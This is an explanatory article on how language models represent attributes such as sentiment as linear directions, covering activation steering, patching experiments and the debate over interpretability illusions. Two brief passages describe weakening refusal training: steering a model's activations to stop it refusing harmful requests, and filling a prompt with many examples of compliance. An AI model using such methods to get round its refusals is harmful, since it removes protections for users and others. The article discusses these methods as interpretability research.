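# High-Level Attributes as Linear Directions in Language Models, and What Steering Can Reach That Prompting Cannot

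## What it means for an attribute to be a direction inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. To write, it picks a piece, appends it to the text and runs again. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some high-level attributes of a text, such as positive sentiment, fear or formality, correspond to directions in the space of these activations. In activation steering, someone with access to the network's internals pushes the activations along such a direction while the model runs, and the output changes to match. The more familiar way to change what a model writes is to change its prompt, the text it takes in.

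Prompting and steering both act on the same internal numbers, which raises the question of whether steering can produce states or behaviour that no prompt could. Researchers have used steering to make models stop refusing harmful requests, and some read those results as a sign that the models' safety training is brittle. But ordinary users can only write prompts, so whether the results apply to them depends on whether a prompt could have the same effect.

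### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are decoder transformers. Such a model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word is one token, the unfinished sentence "The soup was cold and the waiter was" has eight. The model then uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length called its embedding. The model also uses information about word order, which some models add to each embedding as a second vector.

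The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, uses them to mix information drawn from those tokens' vectors, and adds the result to the token's own vector. Information about "cold" can reach the vector at the final "was" this way. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and also adds its result to the vector. After any layer, the vector at a position is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

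After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the vector at the final "was" with a stored vector for that token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.30 for "rude" and 0.04 for "friendly". The model uses the vector at the final position because attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole sentence.

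Here, an activation is the vector at one token position in one layer. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. An eight-token input would therefore produce 256 activations, or about a million numbers.

The residual stream is also the only channel that carries information between the model's layers and token positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. An edit to the stream in layer 10 can therefore affect anything that later layers compute from it. Earlier instructions, too, can affect later tokens only through the stream.

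An attribute is more likely to correspond to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many numbers in the list, than to a single number. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that acts on it to compensate, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no general reason to expect any one number, such as the 1,207th, to mean anything by itself.

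### Reading a direction and adding to it

Write h for an activation and v for a direction of length one. The amount of the attribute in h is the projection

h·v,

which one gets by multiplying the two lists number by number and summing. Steering replaces h with

h + λv,

where λ, the steering coefficient, sets the strength and the sign.

Three invented dimensions are enough to see both at work. Let positive sentiment be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Let the activation at the last token of the soup sentence be h = (1, −2, 3). Its projection is 0.6 − 1.6 + 0 = −1, mildly negative. Steering with λ = 3 gives

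(1, −2, 3) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.8, 0.4, 3),

and the new projection is 1.68 + 0.32 = 2. It rose by exactly λ. The part of h at right angles to v, which is (1.6, −1.2, 3), is the same before and after.

But steering can change more than the attribute it targets. Suppose formality lies along w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is not at right angles to v (their dot product is 0.48). The same edit then also raises formality from 1.2 to 2.64. A large λ causes another problem. At λ = 30 the activation becomes (19, 22, 3), which has a length of about 29, while the part unrelated to sentiment has a length of only 3.6. Transformer layers generally rescale a vector before they operate on it, which shrinks whatever else the vector held about soup and waiters almost to nothing.

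### Three claims under one name

The idea that models represent attributes this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known wording comes from a 2022 paper by Elhage and others: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that its meaning varied among them.

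The survey distinguishes a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false, because experimenters have found language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the features that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, layer, feature and set of texts. The choice of feature matters. In a model trained on records of Othello games, linear classifiers told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy.

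Even for one feature in one layer, people run together three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the attribute is readable, meaning that a simple linear classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the activations. This shows only that the activations contain the information. A probe will use whatever correlates with its labels. If the angry reviews in its training set are the long ones, a direction for length will also separate them from the rest, and pushing along it may only make the text longer. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where classes can be linearly separable without a consistent direction suitable for manipulation.

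The next claim is that changing a model's activation along the direction changes its output in the expected way. The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's 2024 work on a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, and it replied that it was the bridge.

The strongest claim is that the model itself uses the direction, meaning that in an ordinary run later layers depend on the projection to produce the behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set a similar standard for calling something a representation. It must play a causal role in the model's behaviour, and the model must use it in a way that explains its success at the task. They take the bridge experiment as evidence that the feature meets this standard,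 but the experiment alone seems too weak to show that. It set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a value the model did not produce on any of the texts used to measure that maximum, so the response may not show what the feature does at normal strength. Tests within the normal range give better evidence. One can remove the component along v and see whether the model gets worse at the task, or swap in the value from another ordinary run and see whether the answer changes to match.

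Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it, but they count any intervention with the right effect on the output as evidence of use. The finer division is useful for comparing steering with prompting, because steering might exploit a direction that controls the output only at extreme values, while a prompt might never use it.

### From word vectors to transformers

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported regularities in the vectors that recurrent networks had learned for single words. The vector for "king" minus that for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same offset separated the male and female words in each pair. The regularity was less consistent than its fame suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on such analogy tests but below 30% on a larger and more varied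 set.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, studied whole passages rather than single words. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that processes text in order and carries forward a running state, only to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no sentiment labels. When they fitted a classifier to the network's 4,096-unit state, they found that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit's value sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

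They then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. At +1 it produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about blank packages and broken goods, though some of these reviews still contained a sentence of praise. The unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, could therefore be used both to read sentiment and to control it effectively. It is a direction that lies along one coordinate axis, so v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. The network was trained only on reviews, where sentiment is about the most useful thing to track.

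Transformers trained on general text were a harder test. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) reported a sentiment direction in the residual stream of several such models, this time spread across many coordinates.

### The formal version

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, relate directions to probabilities. Let h now be the final vector at the last position and u(y) the stored vector for token y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(h·u(y)), so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are h·(u(queen) − u(king)). This formula holds for any single pair of words. The hypothesis adds the assumption that the differences for many pairs, such as king/queen and man/woman, all point the same way, along some w. Then for every such pair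 the log-odds of the female word equal a positive constant times h·w, so the projection of h onto w measures the concept. By the same formula, adding λd to h shifts the log-odds by λ times d·(u(queen) − u(king)), which is linear in λ. If d is also perpendicular to the word differences for every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as French against English, the odds for those concepts do not change. The measuring direction w and the steering direction d need not be the same under the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, which treats independent concepts as perpendicular and makes the two directions match.

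They checked this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. Of 27 concepts, 26 showed a common direction, and the exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After the words "Long live the", the most likely next token was "king". Adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely, and at the largest coefficient they tried, "king" was no longer among the five most likely tokens.

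The mathematics applies only to the last layer, just before the model picks a token, whereas experimenters mostly find that directions are easiest to read and most effective for steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list that mismatch as an open problem. The mathematics also requires pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no such pair exists for truthfulness. It is also hard to think of one for a character's fear. Evidence that the middle layers represent attributes like these as directions therefore has to come from experiments.

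### Two ways to change the same vector

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering that the model carries out on itself. In the paper's notation, h is the activation at one token of the model's answer to a question. Putting the instruction "be cheerful" before the question and rerunning the model with the same answer tokens changes that activation to h + Δ, while steering changes it to h + λv.

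We can always write a prompt's effect this way, since Δ is only a subtraction, but this leaves open what Δ looks like. Steering usually adds one fixed vector, λv, at every chosen position. This vector is typically an average difference between activations on texts with and without the attribute. A prompt's Δ can differ from token to token and need not point along v. Prompting would amount to ordinary steering only if Δ always lay along a single direction and had the same size, which Heyman and Vandeputte state as two separate, testable assumptions.

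Prompting and steering also differ in how they change the model's vectors. An instruction reaches the answer's vectors through attention and must consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A steering vector can be any list of real numbers, but adding it requires access to the model's internals. Despite these differences, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes their effects on behaviour in the same way, modelling both as shifts in the odds the model assigns to a concept. In this account, examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its starting probability.

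### What "reach" can mean

Whether steering reaches places that prompts cannot depends on what counts as the same place, and there are at least three reasonable answers.

A steered activation is exactly prompt-reachable if some real sequence of tokens, in an unmodified run, produces the identical vector. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under their assumptions, such a sequence almost surely does not exist. A rough count makes this unsurprising. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 prompts of ten tokens, and finitely many points leave almost all of a continuous space empty. A small random change to an activation would almost surely produce a vector outside this finite set too, so exact unreachability does not by itself show that steering has done anything unusual.

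A looser standard calls an activation approximately prompt-reachable if some prompt produces a vector within a stated distance of it. Anyone making this claim must choose the distance and defend it. For example, the steered soup activation is (2.8, 0.4, 3), and a prompt that produced (2.7, 0.5, 3.1) would miss it by 0.17. Another prompt might produce (0, 2.5, −1), which has the same sentiment projection as the steered activation, exactly 2, but misses it by 5.3. Matching the attribute is therefore much easier than matching the state. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of nearness to future work.

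The third standard requires only the same behaviour, regardless of internal states. It can also be stricter or looser, ranging from identical text to the same cheerfulness score from a panel of raters. Very different activations can lead to the same behaviour. When Mishra and colleagues filled a small Llama model's prompt with dozens of examples of compliance with harmful requests, the model refused less often, much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

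If a prompt reproduced the steered vectors exactly, at every position that later layers draw on, the model would behave the same way, because those layers would compute from identical inputs. But the same behaviour can also arise from different vectors, so a proof that no prompt yields the exact state leaves open whether a prompt can come close to that state or produce the same behaviour. The question about behaviour matters to a company whose customers can only type prompts. A researcher who steers a model to learn how it works without steering has more reason to care about closeness, since a state far from anything real text produces may set off computations that the model never otherwise performs.

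## Finding and testing a sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available transformers, at sizes from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are tiny next to current ones, but the study is still a useful test case because the researchers tried several ways of finding the direction, then checked whether sentiment could be read from it and whether changing it changed the output.

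### Five ways to fit a direction

Tigges and colleagues started with the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled the gaps with two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated", drawn from 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. The model's answer was the next token, which should be something like "great" or "terrible". They fitted directions to the activations at 55 of the adjectives and kept the other 30 and all the verbs for testing.

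The simplest method, difference of means, subtracts the average activation on the negative adjectives from the average on the positive ones. Logistic regression, which also uses the labels, finds the weighted sum of an activation's numbers that best predicts whether the word is positive, and the weights form the direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and 2-means clustering use no labels. PCA takes the direction along which the activations vary most. 2-means sorts the activations into two groups by closeness and takes the direction from one group's centre to the other's. Both methods find sentiment only if it is the biggest difference among the activations. The template makes this likely by holding everything else in the sentence fixed.

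Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a direction by its effect on the model's output. It swaps the activations' component along a candidate direction between a positive and a negative review, then measures how far the model's answer shifts towards the other review's answer. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to increase this shift.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods gave similar directions, as measured by the cosine. This is the dot product of two directions of length one, and it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The closest pair, difference of means and logistic regression, had a cosine of 0.991. The pair furthest apart, DAS and 2-means, had a cosine of 0.726, which is an angle of about 43 degrees. That is still close, because an activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and two unrelated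 directions in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A random direction had a cosine of 0.024 or less with each of the five.

Tigges and colleagues concluded that the five directions are noisy estimates of the same direction. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five methods used the same few dozen adjectives in the same sentence. If the positive adjectives also happened to be more common, every method could have picked up word frequency. Results on other words matter more. The 2-means direction, fitted on adjectives, classified the verbs with 100% accuracy in every layer of GPT-2 small except the first and the last. On adverbs, in an unrelated template about a traveller walking somewhere, its accuracy was at chance at the input, reached 84% in layer 6 and fell to 32% at the end of the network. The middle layers seem to represent sentiment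 more generally than the layers at either end.

### Reading sentiment from other text

Tigges and colleagues next tested the directions on ordinary web text. They projected GPT-2 small's first-layer activation at each token onto each direction and collected the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1% of values. GPT-4 then labelled each of these tokens positive, negative or neutral, given a window of 20 tokens around it. The sign of the projection agreed with the label for 78% to 89% of the tokens, depending on the direction. Between the extremes, most tokens were neutral. The human check of GPT-4's labels was cursory, and a test on the extremes gives little evidence of how well the directions rank mildly positive text.

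They also checked whether the direction follows meaning or just individual words. In "You never fail", the word "fail" is negative by itself, but the sentence is a compliment. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the activation at "fail" lies on the negative side, and by layer 10 it has moved to the positive side. Activations flipped in a similar way in all 27 of their examples when measured along the logistic regression direction, and in 21 of 27 along the PCA direction. So by the later layers the projection reflects context, which a list of positive and negative words could not do. With only 27 examples, the differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

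None of this shows that the model uses the direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) cite a case from their work with Konrad in which a linear classifier could tell, from one pretrained model's internal representations, how a text framed a moral question. That information lay almost at right angles to the direction that determined the model's judgments, and it had no measurable effect on them.

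### Changing sentiment by patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Tigges and colleagues used a narrower form, directional patching, which replaces only the component along v. If h is the activation in the run under study and h′ is the one at the same position in the other run, the patched activation is

h + (h′·v − h·v)v.

This looks like steering, but the amount added comes from a real run rather than a coefficient the experimenter picks, so the projection stays within the range that ordinary text produces.

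They measured the result in logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For example, the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible" shows which word the model scores higher and by how much. A shift of 0% means that the patch did not change this difference, and 100% means that the patch changed it to its value in the other run. A stricter measure is how often the patch switched which answer had the higher logit.

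They tested the directions, without refitting them, on the template with held-out adjectives and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human labels. From the treebank, they kept only phrases that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly, which removed 17% of them. They then matched positive and negative phrases with the same number of tokens to make 460 pairs. The patching results below are for Pythia-1.4b, at whichever layer worked best, and the reading results are for GPT-2 small.

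| Direction | Extreme tokens read correctly | Negated words that flipped | Template: shift | Treebank: shift | Treebank: answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 86% | 96% | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 100% | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 89% | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| 2-means | 78% | 96% | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 78% | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
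| Random | – | – | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

All five directions had a large effect on the template, and a random direction had almost none. So Pythia's answers depend on the projection, or at least respond to it within its normal range. Logistic regression classified sentiment most accurately, but patching along its direction reversed only about a sixth of the treebank answers, while patching along the DAS direction reversed just over half.

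The drop from template to treebank has two possible explanations, which the experiment cannot separate. A direction fitted on one adjective in one sentence may be a poor estimate of the direction that matters in real reviews, or part of what makes a real review positive may lie off any single direction. A result from GPT-2 small gives some idea of how much lies off the sentiment direction even on the template. Tigges and colleagues identified the attention heads that contribute most to the model's predictions there and patched them at the adjective and verb. Patching only the sentiment direction, one of 768, cut the logit difference by 54.8%, nearly three quarters of the 75% cut from patching everything.

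### How a patch can mislead

Patching along one direction replaces the component of one run's activation along that direction with the component from another run, and keeps the rest. The resulting vector can be one that no input would produce, and the model may respond to it in ways it never responds to text.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a very small network. The network takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, for a total of x. Makelov and colleagues call the first number disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second dormant, because it would affect the output but is always 0. Patching along the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71, 0), from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activation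 from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5.

By the usual standard this patch is a complete success, since the network behaves as if its input were 5. But in normal runs the signal reaches the output only through the third number, which the patch did not change. The two runs differed in the disconnected number, and the patch used that difference to change the dormant number, which then changed the output.

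Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences that mention Mary and John and then break off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward part of layer 8. DAS nevertheless found a direction among that part's 3,072 hidden numbers, and patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching all 3,072 numbers together slightly increased that preference, by 8%. A matrix turns these numbers into 768 before they reach the rest of the model, so changes along at least 2,304 of their dimensions have no effect. When the researchers removed the part of the DAS direction that lay in such dimensions, the effect of the patch fell to 13.5%, even though patching the removed part alone does nothing.

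Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), from the group that proposed DAS, rejects the label. Its main argument uses the same small network. Makelov and colleagues had treated the third number, with direction (0, 0, 1), as the one that really carries the signal. But that direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't change the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from 5 into 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching along the effective part alone gives only 1.8. The good direction would therefore fail the removal test too.

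Wu and colleagues are right about that. Patching the third number gives the activation (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, because the first and third numbers are always equal in normal runs. Only the full patch, to (5, 0, 5), gives a state that the network reaches by itself. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the line between faithful and illusory directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the axes swaps their roles. They argued that the same rotation would be harder in a transformer, where it would have to mix numbers from separate components.

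The two groups also disagreed about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues thought the evidence looked weak because the patch reversed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component that moves the odds halfway matters even if the answer stays the same, since three such components would be enough to change the answer. The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss than either of these points. It does not depend on how one splits the direction, and it shows that the patch had an effect that the full change in that layer did not have. Such a patch may still reveal something true about the network, as Wu and colleagues hold, but it reveals something the network could do. There is no sign that the network does this when processing these sentences normally.

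According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Grant and colleagues found that patching, DAS and related methods commonly push activations away from their natural distribution. They also analysed when this is harmless.

### What this means for the sentiment result

The sentiment directions lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues thought the danger was smaller. Information can bypass a feed-forward layer, so a patch there can open a path that the model does not normally use. At a given token position, everything from earlier layers has to pass through the residual stream. When Makelov and colleagues ran DAS there on the same Mary-and-John sentences, the direction kept most of its effect in the removal test (127.5%, compared with 140.7% before). *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own patches on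 the same grounds, and adds that its method does not choose subspaces for the size of their effect. Four of the five sentiment directions meet both criteria and look fairly safe. The DAS direction meets only the first, because DAS chooses a direction for the size of its effect.

The 109.8% in the table is suspect for this reason. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked the original code and found that the figure comes from patching the direction at every token position of a layer. Replacing all of that layer's activations would give a shift of exactly 100%, because every later layer would compute from exactly what it would have received from the other review. Patching a single direction therefore scored higher than replacing the whole layer that contains it.

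Their explanation assumes that if the change between two activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole change. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose that going from one review to the other changes the activation by (1, 0), and that the answer depends on the sum of the two numbers. The full patch has an effect of 1. A patch along the direction (0.924, 0.383) changes the activation by (0.854, 0.354), with an effect of about 1.21. This effect is larger only because the patch also changes the second number, which is the same for both reviews.

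Training with an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect tends to produce directions like this. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using film reviews from the same templates. The resulting direction moved the answer about three times as far as the whole activation did. When they changed only the objective, to reward matching the effect of the whole activation, the excess mostly disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

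The published 109.8% is a less clear case. The original code trained the direction by patching only the adjective, so training did not directly reward a large score at every position. The excess over 100% could also be noise. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on Pythia-1.4b and got 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0% to 137.4%. Across seven models, the score ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%.

Either way, DAS's score above 100% doesn't show that it isolated sentiment more cleanly than difference of means, which scored 73.9%. DAS's lead on the treebank may also be partly inflated. But the basic finding does not depend on DAS. Difference of means uses no information about the model's output, and patching along its direction still moved the treebank answers by 27.5%, compared with 0.1% for a random direction.

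### One direction or several

Tigges and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the direction they had found. Sentiment might be a single axis with a positive and a negative end, or the model might have separate directions for positive and negative, and the fitted direction might only be the difference between them. They concluded that the question has no definite answer, because they also found a direction x for emotionally charged words of either kind. If y is the sentiment direction, then x + y is a direction for positive sentiment and x − y is one for negative sentiment. Adding and subtracting those two recovers x and y, so both pairs describe the same plane. Tigges and colleagues also suspected that sentiment would split into more specific features, in which case their direction would be a kind of average over several sentiment tasks.

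A single direction cannot represent some attributes. The standard example is the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues reported are arranged in a circle. If the seven days sit at equal steps around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday and Sunday both have a projection of 0.62 onto the Monday direction, so the projection cannot tell them apart. No fixed steering vector can turn every day into the next either, because moving Monday to Tuesday takes the vector (−0.38, 0.78), while moving Thursday to Friday takes (0, −0.87).

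To test whether sentiment needs more than one dimension, Tigges and colleagues used DAS to patch two or three directions at once. On the template, the shift hardly changed, at 110.4% with two directions and 110.2% with three. On the treebank, it fell from 47.0% with one direction to 42.8% with two and 35.9% with three, so the added dimensions seem to have captured quirks of the template. This is weak evidence for a single direction, because the template varies in little except sentiment and DAS could not have learned from it about dimensions that matter only in richer text.

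Specific emotions take up more than one dimension. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, prompted Llama-3.2-3B to respond to the same events with each of six emotions. The last-token activations separated into clusters from about layer 9. By layer 12, anger was near disgust and sadness was near fear, while happiness and surprise were separate from the rest. A positive-to-negative axis would capture only part of that arrangement.

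It might still be the largest part. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, tested this without using positive or negative labels. Radwan collected about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then averaged the final-token activations within each category to get nine points, called centroids. Radwan calls the direction along which the centroids spread most the valence axis, after the psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is.

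In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the projection onto this axis separated positive from negative treebank sentences with an AUC of 0.772. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 0.828, so the axis came close even though the method had no information about which emotions were pleasant. The passages were essential, since the AUC was 0.50 with the nine emotion words alone. The direction of largest spread is not always valence. When Radwan applied the recipe to recordings of brain activity, the first component behaved more like arousal, with joy and fear on the same side.

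Radwan then removed the axis from every activation in the model by directional ablation, which replaces h with h − (h·v)v. Sentiment accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, where it ended at chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average. These drops are less informative than they seem, because Radwan measured accuracy with a separate classifier trained on the model's unaltered activations, not from the model's own answers. If that classifier relied on the axis, it would fail without it even if the model could still reach the right answer another way. In Llama the classifier still scored 82%, so much of the information about sentiment remained in other directions.

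Steering gave a different ranking of the models. Radwan added multiples of the axis during generation and checked whether larger coefficients went with more positive text. The rank correlation was moderate for the Llama and Mistral models in the main results, between 0.37 and 0.45, and below 0.05 for the Qwen and Gemma models. Qwen had the largest drops under ablation but no usable response to steering. At least for this axis, a classifier's dependence on a direction does not imply that adding the direction will change what the model writes.

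### What a shared direction leaves out

Templated text also doesn't show how much sentiment varies with the way people express it. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. It wrote every version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, from specialists to children, for a total of 3,536 texts. For each event and style, Du and colleagues subtracted the activation on the bad version from the activation on the good one, then averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction.

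They ran this on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On new events, the average difference for the tones or for the audiences pointed almost exactly the same way as the shared direction, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975. But for an individual pair of texts, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. A typical pair pointed about 57 to 65 degrees away from it, and removing the shared component left 83% to 91% of the length. Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever differs from pair to pair.

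Some of the remainder must be ordinary wording, since a good and a bad version of an event differ in more than sentiment, but the remainder also depended on style. Du and colleagues took the remainder for a new event and guessed its tone or audience by finding the closest average. This was more accurate than guessing with shuffled labels, by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and 5 to 33 for audience. Changing bad news into good news thus moves the activation somewhat differently in formal than in casual prose. Most of this pattern fits into two dimensions each for tone and audience.

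It is less clear whether the pattern affects what a model writes. Du and colleagues steered the tone of Llama's output using tone vectors from which they had removed the sentiment component. GPT-4o judged the steered text closer to the intended tone than a control in 564 of 608 blind comparisons, and 150 of the 152 steered outputs kept the required good or bad outcome. This shows that steering can change tone while leaving sentiment alone. But because the tone vectors were averaged over good and bad versions, the experiment does not test the part of the sentiment change that depends on tone, which so far has passed only reading tests.

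Steering with the shared direction adds only what good-news texts have in common. Rewriting the text from bad news to good news also makes the leftover changes, which accounted for 70% to 83% of the squared difference in these models.

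## How sentiment becomes attached to a particular entity

A text can contain several attitudes at once, as in "John hates parties, Mark loves parties". A sentiment direction gives each activation a single number, say −1 at "hates" and +1 at "loves". These numbers show one negative attitude and one positive one, but not who holds each. If the model averaged them, it would get 0, the same result as if John loved parties and Mark hated them. To continue "John feels very" correctly, the model needs to connect John with the −1, a connection researchers call binding.

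### The party stories

Tigges and colleagues studied the problem with short stories about two people. One "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", while the other loves them. Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with one of their names followed by "feels very". The next word should be something like "excited" for the person who loves parties and "nervous" for the person who hates them, so the researchers measured the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model they tested that could do the task.

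They used path patching to trace how the model attaches sentiment to a particular entity. Path patching is a kind of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. The components here are attention heads. Each layer has several, each with its own attention weights. Head 12.2, for example, is head 2 in layer 12.

Suppose a story says "John hates parties," and ends with "John feels very". Information about John's attitude first gathers at the comma after "parties". Several attention heads then copy it from the comma to two tokens near the end of the story, the repeated name "John" and the word "feels". Head 12.17 is by far the most important for this copying. At the final token, "very", the five heads with the most influence on the answer (12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5) draw mostly on "John" and "feels" rather than on "hates". Three of the five also do some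 of the earlier copying from the comma. They can do both because each head runs at every position, and heads in later layers can use what heads in earlier layers have written.

Tigges and colleagues use the term "summarization motif" for cases where a model collects sentiment at a token that has none of its own, such as a comma or a name, and later reads it from there. They found a weaker version in GPT-2 small, on the template about a single film. Attention heads 7.1 and 7.5 copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second occurrence of "movie", and head 8.5 mostly read it there. Patching the first two heads shifted the logit difference by only 7% and 4%, and other heads read the adjective and verb directly.

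The circuit explains how sentiment gets from the comma to the answer, but not why a head at the repeated "John" attends to the comma after John's clause rather than the one after Mark's. Tigges and colleagues did not try to reconstruct the whole circuit, and this missing part determines whose sentiment the model uses.

### How much passes through punctuation

To measure how much the commas matter, the researchers patched value vectors, which hold the information that attention heads draw from each token, with those from a story in which the two preferences were reversed. They froze the attention weights at their original values, because the patch could otherwise have caused the model to give the commas less weight.

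Patching each preference phrase together with its comma cut the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma cut it by 38%, and patching only the two commas cut it by 37%. The commas therefore carried about as much of the relevant information as the words they followed. The reversed story also has one person who loves parties and one who hates them, so the effect comes from who has which attitude, not from the overall mood of the text. But the researchers patched both commas at once, so the result doesn't show whether changing only John's comma would also have changed Mark's mood.

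Punctuation mattered more when more text followed it. In another version, each preference ended in a full stop, and the researchers added irrelevant sentences after it about the colour of the person's hat and when he wore it. They then compared the effect of patching the full stops with that of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
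|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models with longer contexts may rely on such summaries even more. Four data points from one template are weak evidence for that, and the ratio can rise simply because the phrases matter less.

Another test for the pattern used real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It included only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50%, so the 38-point drop eliminated about 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

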